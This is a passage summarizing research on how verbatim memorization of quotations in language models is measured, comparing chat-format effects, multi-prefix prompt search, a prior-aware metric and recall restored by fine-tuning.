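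The format of a chat has a much larger effect. Chat software separates the user's text from the model's reply with special markers, so a model given a prefix has to begin a new reply with the suffix instead of continuing the same text. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, measured this effect with 95 famous quotations. By their test, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had memorized 89.5 percent of the quotations without the markers and 20.0 percent with them. For Qwen3 14B, the rates were 82.1 and 68.4 percent. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the lower rates can't mean that it had memorized less.

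A test called *multi-prefix memorization* automatically searches for multiple prompts, usually meaningless strings of tokens, that make the model output a quotation exactly. The quotation counts as memorized if the search finds enough prompts that are sufficiently different from each other. For Pythia 12B, 83 percent of the quotations met this standard, while 46 percent passed an ordinary test that used the quotation's opening words as the prompt.

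Dang and Mohaisen also changed one or two words in each quotation and repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B. The rate fell from 84 to 3 percent. For 94 of the 95 altered quotations, the search at some point found a prompt that produced the original instead. This is good evidence that the model had stored the exact wording, not just the idea.

The evidence for the test as a general standard is weaker. The number of prompts it requires rises with a score for how well the model already recalls the text, so the test is stricter for better-memorized quotations. Dang and Mohaisen also support the test by showing that the search succeeds much more often for memorized quotations than for the rest, but they used the same search to decide which quotations were memorized. As a control, they searched for prompts for 1,000 random token strings and found none. Fluent sentences that the model had not seen would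 be a more demanding control. A similar search did find a prompt for one such sentence, the Jalen Brunson quotation.

Another method leads to almost the opposite conclusion about text that many prompts can produce. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) checks whether a suffix stays probable after prefixes taken from other training documents and, if it does, classifies the suffix as common text rather than memorized text. About 40 percent of the passages in a widely used extraction test set were common in this sense. The two approaches are compatible for a stock phrase, which any ordinary prefix might lead to, and for a rare sentence that only specially built prompts produce. They conflict on a famous quotation, which can be both common and memorized word for word.

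Text that appears only after an unusual prompt should count as memorized if the prompt didn't supply it and the model wouldn't produce comparable unseen text as easily. The same applies to text that a chat model has learned not to output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further fine-tuning can bring back recall that chat training had suppressed, although the amount is disputed.
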